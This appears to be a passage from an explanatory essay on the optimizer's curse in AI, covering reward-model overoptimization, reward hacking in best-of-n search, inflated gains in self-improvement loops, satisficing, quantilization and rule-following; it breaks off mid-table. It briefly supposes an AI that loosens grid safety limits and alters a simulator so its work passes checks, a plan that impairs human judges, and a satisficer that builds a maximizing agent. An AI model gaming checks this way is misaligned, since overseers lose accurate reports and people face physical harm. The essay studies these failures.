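The more states there are, the more likely it is that an AI seriously overrates at least one. Suppose there are a million states and the best is worth 0.9. The AI gives a randomly picked 1% of them random ratings between 0 and 1, and rates the rest correctly. At least one of the 10,000 random ratings will almost certainly exceed 0.9, so the AI will choose a wrongly rated state. On average, the chosen state will be worth as much as an average state, rather than the worst one. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on how bad an average state is.

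### How much information a safe target needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes that an average state is much worse than the present. An untrained robot that moves at random will probably fall over and do little harm, but a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random target might rearrange the world into something people would find worthless. The paper sets a threshold between the values of these two outcomes and defines a catastrophe as any result below it.

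In their model, the designers fix the target before the AI learns about its environment. They prove that avoiding catastrophe on average requires the target to contain at least this many bits of information about what people value:

bits ≥ (1/p) · [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

Here v is the catastrophe threshold, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1 and a typical one about 0. q is the average result of maximizing the best target chosen without any information, plus half its standard deviation. p is the maximum chance that a capable AI could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. The bracket is roughly the information needed to pick out a good outcome. The designers don't know which outcomes will be possible, so the target has to identify good ones for about 1/p different situations.

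If v is 0.5, q is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the target needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which designers could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive because a full description of one outcome might take terabytes and the target might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But if many outcomes are good, picking one out takes much less information than describing it in full.

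The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an AI that learned that one blackout is bad would learn nothing about an almost identical blackout. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with the same value, where p becomes the chance of reaching the most attainable group. They argue that this chance could be just as small, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. If the AI could almost always reach some group, such as all the futures in which the power grid keeps working, the requirement in this example would fall to about 4 bits.

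Their other main result concerns AIs with limited capability. They add a penalty for departing from the best policy available without any information, so a larger penalty means weaker optimization. Under mild conditions, some combination of target and optimization level does better than that uninformed policy, however little information the designers can supply. Too little optimization gains almost nothing, and too much leads to catastrophe if the target contains too little information. They call this "Goldilocks' Law".

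Suppose an AI manages the software of a power grid, and its target rewards few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. An incompetent AI would struggle to get any change accepted. A very capable one might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so the software still passes. An AI of intermediate ability might just fix faults. But the theorem doesn't establish how much optimization is safe, and the guaranteed improvement could be tiny.

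Neither result covers an AI whose target changes as it learns what people want. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could give the AI feedback while it acts, and that the AI could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. In Yudkowsky's heroin example, this would help only if people's objections could still change the AI's target after it had scanned the brain.

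## What happens when AI systems search harder against a score

These theorems describe what optimizing a proxy can do under stated assumptions, and researchers have also measured its effects in experiments. In a typical experiment, an AI system searches for high-scoring outputs, and the researchers enlarge the search in steps. At each step, they check the outputs against a separate measure of quality that the search never uses.

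### The rise and fall of true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), which first appeared in 2022, reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on data labelled by the gold model, and the search used only the proxy's scores. This let them measure true reward, meaning the gold model's score, for as many outputs as they liked.

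As the search grew, true reward rose and then fell. Gao and his colleagues plotted it against the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from that of the original model. For best-of-n, this is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the fitted curve is:

true reward = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and the curve peaks at d = α/2β. Suppose α is 1 and β puts the peak at 100 candidates:

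| Candidates | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.88 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 0.21 |

The decline is slow at first because d grows slowly with n. In this example, a search ten times too large loses 8% of the peak reward, but one 10,000 times too large loses 78%.

The team's forum post, *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, connects the terms of the curve to the variants of Goodhart's law. The first term, αd, fits the regressional variant well. In the normal model, the true value of the chosen act is proportional to κ(n), and κ(n) is about 1.3 times d whether n is 10, 100 or 1,000. If the proxy's errors were normal and independent, the first term would describe the results almost by itself. The second term, −βd², measures the departure from that model and is why true reward eventually falls.

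The preprint *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also compares language models of different sizes. Larger models wrote better answers and gained less from optimization. But the gap between proxy and gold scores, which corresponds to post-decision disappointment, was about the same across sizes, and the gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence.

When developers use reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n, the fitted curve is d(α − β ln d). According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), this curve also fits methods that train a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. A curve quadratic in d, like the one for best-of-n, fits those results about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

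### How many times can true reward turn?

Gao and his colleagues found their curve by fitting data. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tried to prove that such a shape is unavoidable. They rank all possible answers by proxy score on a scale from 0 to 1. Best-of-n picks an answer of rank u with probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so if answers of rank u have an average true reward of q(u), the result is:

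average true reward = ∫ q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

A larger n moves the weight towards the top of the ranking. Their theorem states that the average then either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, which leaves four patterns:

| Their name for the pattern | True reward as n grows |
|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises |
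| Immediate decline | Falls throughout |

A small defect in the proxy can produce the second pattern. Suppose true reward rises steadily from 0 at the lowest proxy score to 1 at the 95th percentile, then falls steadily back to 0 at the highest score. A random answer has an average true reward of 0.50. The answer with the highest proxy score averages 0.76 when chosen from 6 answers, about 0.50 when chosen from 30, and only 0.20 when chosen from 100.

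The theorem is too broad as stated because it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose answers are worth 1 if they rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99th, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward then changes direction twice, rising from 0.41 for one answer to 0.63 for the best of 3, falling to 0.29 for the best of 25, and rising again to 0.95 for the best of 300.

If q changes direction at most once as the rank rises, the average true reward also changes direction at most once as n grows. Such a q crosses any given level at most twice, and averaging with the weights n·uⁿ⁻¹ can't add crossings. The average true reward therefore also crosses any level at most twice, which rules out a second change of direction. But developers rarely know the shape of q near the top of the ranking, so they can't predict what a larger search would do from a rise or fall over the first few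 dozen candidates.

Khalaf and his colleagues first tested an artificial defect in the proxy reward. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward among the highest-scoring answers. When they reversed it for the top 5%, a less strict selection rule achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once there were around 50 candidates.

The researchers then trained small proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Some runs with wrong labels showed the same rise and fall without any built-in defect. In those runs, the researchers could find the best number of candidates only by using true rewards.

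### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Unlike best-of-n, which selects once, a growing class of AI systems selects repeatedly. Such a system proposes changes to its own instructions or code, scores them on a set of test items, keeps the best change if it beats the current version, and then repeats the process. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much these systems overstate their progress.

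In Hu and Tang's main experiments, a small language model from the Qwen family starts with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each round it reads the current instruction and four of its mistakes, then writes four new versions. The loop runs for 20 rounds and scores every version on the same 16, 64 or 256 items. The three tasks are sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 other items that the loop never used for selection.

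Their model of a single round divides the error into two parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + unshared error

All four rewrites share an error because the loop compares them with the same current instruction on the same items. If the current instruction happens to do badly on those items, every rewrite looks better than it is, but this doesn't change their ranking, as with the oil-field plans. Errors specific to each rewrite made up about half of the error variance.

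The winner's measured lead over the average rewrite contains only true differences and unshared errors. If these have standard deviations s and e, the share of the lead that is real is s²/(s² + e²), which is the reliability formula again. Suppose s is 5 percentage points and e is 5.6 points with 16 items. With 256 items, e falls to 1.4 points:

| Items | Winner's measured lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|
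| 16 | 7.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 256 | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

To measure how much of a winner's lead survives, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on all 600 held-out items and split those items into two parts. They picked each round's winner on one part and checked its lead on the other. When they picked the winner on 16 items, only 1% to 51% of its lead survived, depending on the task and model. Their statistical model's estimate of this share was off by an average of 6 percentage points. The error fell to 3 points when they replaced the model's normal distribution of true gains with the actual one, which included a few disastrous rewrites. They took the model's inputs from the same data, so this tests its form more than its ability to predict.

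The loop then selects a second time, because it keeps the winner only if it beats the current instruction. Suppose the only rewrite is one standard error worse than the current instruction. The loop keeps it about 16% of the time. In those cases, the error favors the rewrite by an average of 1.53 standard errors, so the loop records an improvement of about half a standard error when the change actually made the instruction worse.

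The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were better than the instruction they would have replaced.

### What the loops reported and what they gained

Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses before running their main study, which used eight runs for each combination of task, model and method:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The final score is less inflated with 256 items than with 16 | Supported in three settings; just short of significance in the fourth |
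| The final instruction is better with 256 items | Supported on TREC for both models (by 10.5 and 6.4 points), but not on GSM8K |
| With 16 items, the loop makes the instruction worse on Banking77 | Not supported: a change of −0.6 points |
| A Bayesian rule for accepting rewrites does better | Not supported: 2.1 points worse |
| Confirming each winner on separate items does better | Not supported: 1.6 points worse |

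The clearest result was that the final instruction's score exceeded its accuracy on the held-out items by much more with 16 items (13 to 20 points) than with 256 (1 to 5 points). On Banking77 with 16 items, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy didn't improve.

The Bayesian rule failed even though shrinkage gives the best choice when the prior is right. The four estimates in a round are about equally reliable, so shrinkage doesn't change which rewrite ranks first, only whether the loop accepts it. The rule improved single decisions on new items, mainly by accepting fewer rewrites. But over a whole run the loop reuses the same items, and the proof that shrinkage gives the best choice doesn't cover that reuse. For GSM8K, where the rule did worst, the prior also came from a single earlier run.

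Reusing items may make the loop less likely to accept a new instruction. If the current instruction won partly by luck on the 16 items, a new version has to beat that lucky score. Hu and Tang call this "lock-in". Consistent with this, the measured gains of rewrites that replaced an earlier winner were 5.2 points too high with 16 items, compared with the 9.7 points that the model predicts for new items. Hu and Tang didn't isolate the cause, and drawing new items in every round didn't improve the final instruction in the one setting where they tried it.

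Starting from a good instruction made the contrast sharper. In the first four runs with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, the reported gains for loops with 16 items were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0. For loops with 256 items, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the real gains were 4.3 and 1.8.

Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a published program that improves instructions in a similar way but keeps a pool of candidates. With 16 items and 1,000 evaluations on TREC, the reported gain was 38.8 points and the real gain was 19.2. After 2,250 evaluations, the real gain was no better, at 18.5 points, but the overstatement had grown from about 20 points to 26.5.

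With 256 items and the same 2,250 evaluations, GEPA could build a pool of only 9 candidates instead of 91. Its gain of 19.0 points was almost the same as with the larger pool, and its forecast was about right. As in the earlier example of an agent with 1,000 evaluations, testing fewer candidates more carefully made the forecast much more accurate and hardly changed the quality of the choice. But another program, MIPROv2, gained 11.4 points on TREC with 256 items and only 5.8 with 16, so accurate scoring sometimes improves the choice as well.

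A developer can also check progress by scoring the first and latest instructions on unused items. Doing this with 64 items took about a tenth as many evaluations as a loop with 16 items, removed the average bias from the reported gain, and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, so measuring an improvement of a few points would take several hundred items.

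### Where more search helps and where it hurts

In other experiments, accuracy kept rising as the search grew. *FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5-mini answer difficult research questions by searching a large collection of documents. The method splits each question into requirements. For each candidate answer, the model looks for evidence on every requirement and marks that requirement as supported, contradicted or not found. The method then selects the answer with the largest share of supported requirements.

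On 200 questions, accuracy rose from 49.5% with one answer per question to 67.5% with 12 and 70.0% with 16. Taking the most common answer hardly helped, because wrong answers were often more common than right ones. Choosing by the model's stated confidence helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. The researchers had corrected some reference answers after their method exposed errors in the benchmark, but they found only ten such errors, too few to explain a rise of 20 points.

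The benefit depended heavily on how the method treated missing evidence. With four candidates, accuracy was 60.5% when Zhao and colleagues counted only supported requirements. When they also counted requirements for which the model had found no evidence, accuracy dropped to 50.5%, barely above that of a single answer.

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, provide an example of harm. They ran beam search, the step-by-step search described earlier, with two different scorers. One judged whether each step was correct. The other predicted whether a partial solution would lead to the right final answer. Both were versions of the same model and had learned from mathematics problems:

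| Method | MATH (mathematics) | ScienceQA (science) | CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no search | 70.6% | 56.0% | 35.1% |
| Beam search on step correctness | 77.4% | 44.8% | 31.1% |
| Beam search on predicted final answer | 80.1% | 64.8% | 49.9% |

Searching for correct steps improved accuracy in mathematics, the scorer's own subject, but reduced it by 11 points in science. In tests on 100 questions each from ScienceQA and MATH, this search began to lose accuracy on ScienceQA with three parallel solutions but remained competitive on MATH as the search grew.

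The second scorer improved accuracy in all three, so an unfamiliar subject isn't the whole explanation. Fadeeva and her colleagues observe that a step can be correct without getting any closer to an answer. A model that restates the problem, for example, makes no mistakes. Step correctness is therefore a proxy for the right final answer, and a search that optimizes it can favour solutions that make no progress.

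Selecting the final answer by step score also lowered accuracy. When the researchers took the most common answer among the five surviving solutions instead of the answer from the solution with the highest step score, accuracy on ScienceQA rose from 44.8% to 62.1%. So the right answer was often among the surviving solutions even when the highest-scoring solution was wrong.

A larger search's results depend on whether better scores still go with better answers among the candidates it brings to the top. The amount of search doesn't explain why some results are good and others bad. As explained earlier, independent errors of equal size wouldn't make a search worse than a single answer. In one set of beam searches by Dalal and colleagues, the two best candidates had nearly equal scores in 44% of selections. Choosing between them was nearly random, which wastes effort but leaves accuracy about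 the same.

Dalal and his colleagues suggest trying a slightly wider search on a small set of labelled problems before running a much wider one. This would detect a scorer that is useless or harmful from the start, but not one that fails only among the highest scores, like the one in the example where the best of 6 beats the best of 100.

### Stronger generators and shared mistakes

The wrong answers also change as AI systems improve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), from Microsoft Research India, compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with a fixed list of tests for each. A longer list, HumanEval+, showed which programs were really correct. Of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, 1.5% passed the original tests, the lowest rate of the 17 models, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. More capable models had higher rates of false passes, and the correlation was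 almost perfect. A likely reason is that a strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle, so a short list of tests misses them.

This doesn't make strong models worse overall, because they produce fewer wrong programs. But it does limit what more sampling can achieve. If a model solves a problem with probability p, and a share f of its wrong programs pass, then the share of passing programs that are correct is:

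p/(p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time and every correct program passes the check. If 1.5% of incorrect programs also pass, 88% of the passing programs are correct. If 31% of incorrect programs pass, only 26% are. Generating more programs makes it more likely that at least one passes, but it can't raise the chance of choosing a correct program above this limit. With a pass/fail check, success therefore levels off instead of falling.

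The effect can come from where the developer sets the passing score. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on mathematics answers. With the same passing score for both generators, 16 of them passed a stronger generator's wrong answers more often than a weaker one's. When he adjusted the passing score for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did. Developers can make this adjustment for a numerical score but not for a fixed list of tests, which they would have to extend. The HumanEval comparison stops at GPT-4o, now an old model, so it doesn't show how often current models' errors pass such tests.

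Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. About a third of the wrong mathematics answers in Iyengar's data convinced at least six of eight AI judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one made almost no difference to accuracy on the mathematics questions. On a set of difficult science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the majority vote raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidate answers.

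He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, deliberately created a shared mistake by adding a misleading statement to the descriptions of programming problems, without changing what a correct program had to do. Suppose a description wrongly suggests that every input list will be sorted. A program written from that description may fail on unsorted lists, and a model that writes tests from the same description is less likely to include an unsorted list.

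In one experiment, researchers generated 64 programs for each problem and chose one using tests that a model had written. Misleading statements in the instructions reduced the accuracy of the chosen program by 4 to 14 points. For one model on HumanEval+, they raised the share of problems where the method chose a wrong program despite having a correct one available from 5% to 12%. Removing the misleading statement from only the test writer's instructions made these failures less common. A check that didn't depend on the statement recovered more correct programs than extra samples or tests did.

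Even so, in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, the chosen program was correct more often than the first one generated. The shared mistake reduced the benefit of searching but didn't eliminate it.

### From test answers to acts

The inflation of the winner's score applies most directly to choosing acts by their consequences, because the reasoning is the same whether the options are instructions or health programmes. A foundation that repeatedly adjusts a programme and keeps whichever version does best in the same few villages should expect to overstate its progress, as happened in Hu and Tang's loops.

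The number of candidates at which true quality peaks, whether 6 or 1,000, depends on the scorer and on the options it ranks, so it doesn't carry over from one setting to another. The researchers could find the peak because they could check the scores against held-out items, correct answers or a gold model. An agent choosing acts usually has no comparable check until after it has acted. Reviews of past grants serve a similar purpose, but they arrive years later and cover only the grants the funder made.

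These experiments also give little evidence of how bad the worst choices could be. On a mathematics test every wrong answer counts as zero, so a poor selection can lose at most one correct answer. The harm an act can do has no such limit, and a search that favours a badly overrated act could do far more harm than choosing at random. But many of the scorers here were small models used outside their subject or trained on faulty labels. A more capable agent with better models of the world might search much further before its choices got worse.

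Zhao and colleagues also had the advantage of questions that specified what a correct answer had to satisfy, and documents that already contained the evidence. An agent planning a vaccination programme can check in advance whether the clinics have refrigerators, but it can't look up how many children the programme will save. For the most important consequences, the correct mark would therefore often be "not found". When Zhao and colleagues counted such gaps in a candidate's favour, searching lost nearly all its benefit. The same mistake in planning would most favour plans with many unexamined consequences.

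An agent that uses one model of the world both to invent plans and to predict their results is in much the same position as the programs in the experiment by He and his colleagues. If the model contains the false assumption that parents will bring their children back for a second dose, the agent will propose plans that depend on this and predict that they will succeed. Attendance records from an earlier programme might reveal the error, but comparing more of these plans wouldn't.

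## Alternatives to taking the highest estimate

An agent that can't check its plans before acting can still change how it chooses among them. It can stop searching sooner, lower doubtful estimates, choose partly at random, or follow a rule instead of comparing estimates.

### Taking the first act that is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in 1956 for accepting an option that meets a set standard without looking for the best one. In the simplest version, the agent examines acts one at a time and takes the first whose estimate exceeds a threshold.

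Satisficing, or accepting the first act whose estimate reaches a threshold, doesn't remove the optimizer's curse, because the agent still selects an act for its high estimate. In the normal model with τ and σ both equal to 1, an agent with a threshold of 2 examines about 13 acts on average. The act it accepts has an average estimate of 2.64 and an average true value of 1.32. If the agent always examined 13 acts and took the one with the highest estimate, the average true value would be 1.18. Satisficing does slightly better because the agent keeps looking when the first acts seem poor and stops when it finds a promising one.

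Satisficing helps much more when a few errors are very large. In the earlier example of rare blunders, which added an average of 100 to 1% of estimates, an agent that took the highest of 1,000 estimates got an act worth 0.01. A satisficer's results depend on its threshold:

| Threshold | Acts examined on average | Chance that the accepted estimate is a blunder | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
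| 1 | 6 | 6% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 31 | 30% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 91 | 88% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 104 | almost 100% | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 2, the satisficer does well even if a billion acts are available, because it never looks at most of them. If the threshold is 4, it rejects nearly every act whose estimate is accurate and keeps searching until it finds a large overestimate. To set the threshold, the agent therefore needs to know something about the prior, namely roughly how good the best acts are.

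A threshold can also change how people respond to a measure. A reader commenting on *When to use quantilization*, an essay on a related method, gives the example of teachers paid according to their students' test scores. If the school instead pays a fixed bonus for reaching a certain score, good teachers who expect to reach it have no reason to teach to the test, though weak teachers still do. The essay's author replied that nothing in the example limits how far teachers might exploit the test.

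The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raises a different problem, that a satisficer could exceed its threshold by building a second agent that maximizes. The satisficer has no reason to reject this option if its estimated value is high enough.

### Penalizing uncertain estimates

A pessimistic agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate before comparing them. The simplest penalty is some multiple of the standard error. In Yudkowsky's example, where the bad acts have much larger errors than the good ones, the penalty reduces the chance of taking a bad act, but less so on a longer list:

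| Penalty | Chance of a bad act, five of each kind | Chance of a bad act, fifty of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | almost 100% |
| One standard error | 40% | 99% |
| Two standard errors | 5% | 41% |
| Three standard errors | 0.3% | 3% |

A penalty that works for ten acts can fail for a hundred. Shrinkage with the right prior works for a list of any length, but a penalty requires only the standard errors, which the agent may know better than the prior. However, a penalty also makes the agent pass over some good acts that are hard to estimate.

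Scoring models for AI usually give no standard error, so researchers need another measure of uncertainty. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use unfamiliarity. They train a small neural network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. When the small network predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike those it learned from, and the reward model's score is probably less trustworthy. The corrected score is:

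corrected score = reward model's score − λ · (prediction error)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues trained the small network on a language model's answers to GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. They then had the same language model, Llama-3.2-3B, write up to 512 answers to each new question. Besides GSM8K, they tested harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and reasoning tasks outside mathematics (BIG-Bench Hard):

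| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone, 512 answers | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model alone, best number of answers | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Reward model with penalty, 512 answers | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone, 512 answers | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty improved the choice among 512 answers on all three tests. On GSM8K, accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its peak, although the text describes it as rising throughout. On the other two tests, stopping the search at the right point worked better than combining the penalty with the reward model's score.

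Finding that point requires knowing the correct answers, and so does choosing λ well, though training the small network does not. On GSM8K, accuracy with 512 answers ranged from 72.5% with a weak penalty to 81.0% with a strong one.

On the two harder tests, the penalty worked best without the reward model, so the reward model's scores were making the choice worse. Choosing by the penalty alone means picking the most typical-looking answer. This worked well because the reward model was so unreliable, but with a reliable one it would throw away useful information.

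Yu and colleagues describe a wrong answer to a laundry problem that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th. The answer was long and looked careful but ignored the required format, which may be what the small network detected. Because that network learned from right and wrong answers alike, a common mistake would look familiar and escape the penalty. A vaccination plan based on a false assumption would also escape it if most of the agent's other plans shared that assumption.

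Larger versions of the small network predicted the reward model's responses more accurately but did not give a better penalty. Final accuracy was 78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82% for the simpler versions. This is probably because a very good predictor also does well on unusual answers, so its errors no longer distinguish them from ordinary ones.

### Choosing at random from the top of a trusted distribution

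In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a method called quantilizing that limits harm without any measure of uncertainty. The agent takes three steps:

1. It starts from a trusted distribution of acts, such as the acts a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one.
2. It ranks these acts by estimated value and keeps the top fraction q.
3. It picks one of those at random, in proportion to its probability in the trusted distribution.

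Write γ(a) for the probability of act a in the trusted distribution and P(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. An act in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other act becomes impossible. So for every act:

P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Let c(a) be the harm that act a does, which is never negative and which the agent may know nothing about. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all acts gives:

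expected harm = Σ P(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a)

The last sum is the expected harm of an act drawn from the trusted distribution. The bound holds no matter how wrong the estimates are, because the proof does not use them.

Suppose a foundation trusts its experienced staff to propose programmes, but one in 100,000 of their proposals would cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people. A proposal drawn at random has an expected harm of 0.1 deaths. If the foundation draws at random from only the 1% of proposals with the highest estimates (q = 0.01), the chance of disaster is at most one in 1,000 and the expected harm is at most 10 deaths. The risk reaches these limits only if every disastrous proposal is in that top 1%. An agent that maximizes over all the proposals is certain to choose a disastrous one if it has the highest estimate.

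Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee gets a higher average estimate. A method that makes any act more than 1/q times as likely could break the guarantee, since all the harm might come from that act.

Best-of-n offers similar protection if the candidates come from the trusted distribution. An act can win only if it is among the n candidates, which has probability at most n·γ(a). Taking the best of 100 therefore has the same harm bound as quantilizing with q = 0.01. In the normal model with τ and σ both 1, best-of-100 gets a true value of 1.77, compared with 1.88 for the quantilizer. Most of the benefit comes from sampling a limited number of trusted acts, which a short search already does.

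A satisficer that draws acts from the trusted distribution is also a quantilizer, with q equal to the share of acts that pass its threshold. But that share may be unknown. If only one act in a billion passes, the satisficer keeps drawing until one does, and the bound on its expected harm is a billion times the expected harm of an act drawn from the trusted distribution.

### How large the fraction should be

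*When to use quantilization* works out which q gives the best guarantee. If a trusted act does hidden harm of k on average, the agent can count on at least:

guaranteed value = (average visible value of the top fraction q) − k/q

Suppose the visible value is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and k is 0.01:

| Fraction q | Average visible value | Largest possible hidden harm | Guaranteed value |
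|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 2% | 2.42 | 0.50 | 1.92 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The best fraction here is between 2% and 3%. If trusted acts did 100 times as much hidden harm, the best fraction would be about 80%, which is close to copying the trusted distribution. The agent therefore needs an estimate of how much hidden harm trusted acts do, which the method does not provide.

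*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, warns that lowering q will seem to improve performance until a "possibly sudden" failure. This happens in the blunder example, where lowering q from 5% to 1% raises the agent's average estimate from 22 to 100 while the true value of its acts falls from 1.7 to 0.1.

The guarantee also assumes that hidden effects are only harmful. If they could be arbitrarily good or bad, a quantilizer might keep the harmful acts and discard the beneficial ones that had offset them. The essay concludes that only copying the trusted distribution is safe in that case, and that this may be the right model for an AI with fully general tasks. But if hidden losses have a known upper limit, the agent may do better by maximizing.

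Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. If a disaster requires one particular act today and another tomorrow, an agent that quantilizes separately each day with q = 0.01 can make that pair 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely. The bound stays at 100 only if the total harm is the sum of the harms from each act.

The main drawback is that the same arithmetic limits the chance of choosing an exceptionally good act. If one in a million acts drawn from the trusted distribution would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in 10,000 chance of choosing such an act. A quantilizer that builds another agent also has no particular reason to make that agent a quantilizer, as *Embedded Agency* points out, unless the trusted distribution makes other designs unlikely.

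### Would a capable agent mislead itself?

These methods are restrictions that designers impose, but Turner and Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, suggest that an agent could have its own reasons to avoid the problem. Suppose an AI is supposed to make diamonds, and a panel of people spends 5,000 years judging how many diamonds each possible plan would produce. One possible plan impairs the judges and leads them to report an enormous number, so an AI that rates every plan and takes the one with the highest rating will find it.

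Turner argues that this happens because the AI wants high ratings. An AI that wants diamonds would lose by choosing such a plan, since the plan produces few diamonds. If it also understands the optimizer's curse, it can predict that rating every possible plan would mislead it, so it would instead consider a few plans and think about which kinds are worth considering. Turner reported considering at most three plans in most planning sessions.

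One commenter replied that such an agent still picks the best of the plans it considers, and may find a misleading one among them. People already search this way, the commenter argued, and they still join cults and invent destructive ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and would come across dangerous ideas about as often. Turner answered that many of those ideas are designed by other people to be persuasive, but conceded that dangerous ideas were probably more common than he had assumed. He maintained that the risk would be far smaller than for an agent that searches everything.

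The same commenter worried that an AI that limits its search would lose out to competitors that don't. Turner thought the opposite, because an agent that searches everything wastes effort defending its judgement against its own search.

Turner's argument works if the agent knows its own errors well enough to decide where to stop. In the blunder example, the best search covers about 25 acts and yields a true value of 1.5. An agent that believes blunders are ten times rarer than they are would search about 130 acts and get about 0.7, which is better than it would get from 1,000 acts but only about half of what the best search yields. A short list also offers little protection if the agent has learned to propose only plans that it rates highly, because the selection then happens before the list is made.

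### Following rules

People limit their own calculations by following rules such as keeping promises. An act consequentialist can consistently follow such rules. Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. Someone can believe that the right act is the one with the best consequences and also that trying to calculate those consequences leads to worse acts.

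Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, reports that nearly all consequentialists recommend a decision procedure made up mostly of familiar rules. He gives four reasons:

- People often don't know all their options, what each might lead to, how likely the results are or how much they matter.
- Finding out can cost more than it gains. Someone who walks to work for months while comparing two cheap bicycles loses more time than a better choice could save.
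- People make mistakes, especially in a hurry, and tend to underestimate the harm to others of acts that benefit themselves.
- Nobody could rely on a person who would lie or steal whenever a calculation favoured it.

His rules forbid violence, theft, lying and promise-breaking. They also require people to look after their children and friends and to do some good for others. Another rule requires people to prevent disasters, and it overrides the rest. The list has to stay fairly short, because complicated rules are hard to teach and remember.

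A procedure for choosing acts can do well even if it never selects the best one. Hooker compares a procedure that leads to 990 best acts and 10 disasters with one that leads to 1,000 acts that are each slightly worse than the best. If a best act is worth 10, a slightly worse one 9 and a disaster −1,000, the total value is −100 for the first procedure and 9,000 for the second.

The optimizer's curse adds to these reasons even when people are unbiased. Suppose breaking a promise makes things worse by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 5 across cases, and a person's estimates have a standard error of 10. If they break a promise whenever the estimate favours it, they will break about 19% of their promises, expecting to gain about 6 each time but losing about 7 on average.

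That is a loss of about 1.3 for every promise the person makes. Someone who knew the exact consequences would break only about 2% of promises and gain 0.04 more per promise than someone who kept them all. The simple rule of keeping every promise therefore achieves almost all of the available value in this case.

### Comparing rules with acts

Rules have two statistical advantages. People can judge a rule by its results across many cases, which averages out much of the error, and they usually compare only a few rules. But a rule can't adapt to each situation, so the best rule is worth less than the best act.

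Suppose an agent compares 1,000 acts with τ = 1 and σ = 3. Alternatively, it compares 10 rules, each judged on 100 cases with independent errors of the same size. The error for a rule then has a standard deviation of 3/√100 = 0.3. Let the rules' true values have a standard deviation of 0.7:

| Choice | Average true value | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|
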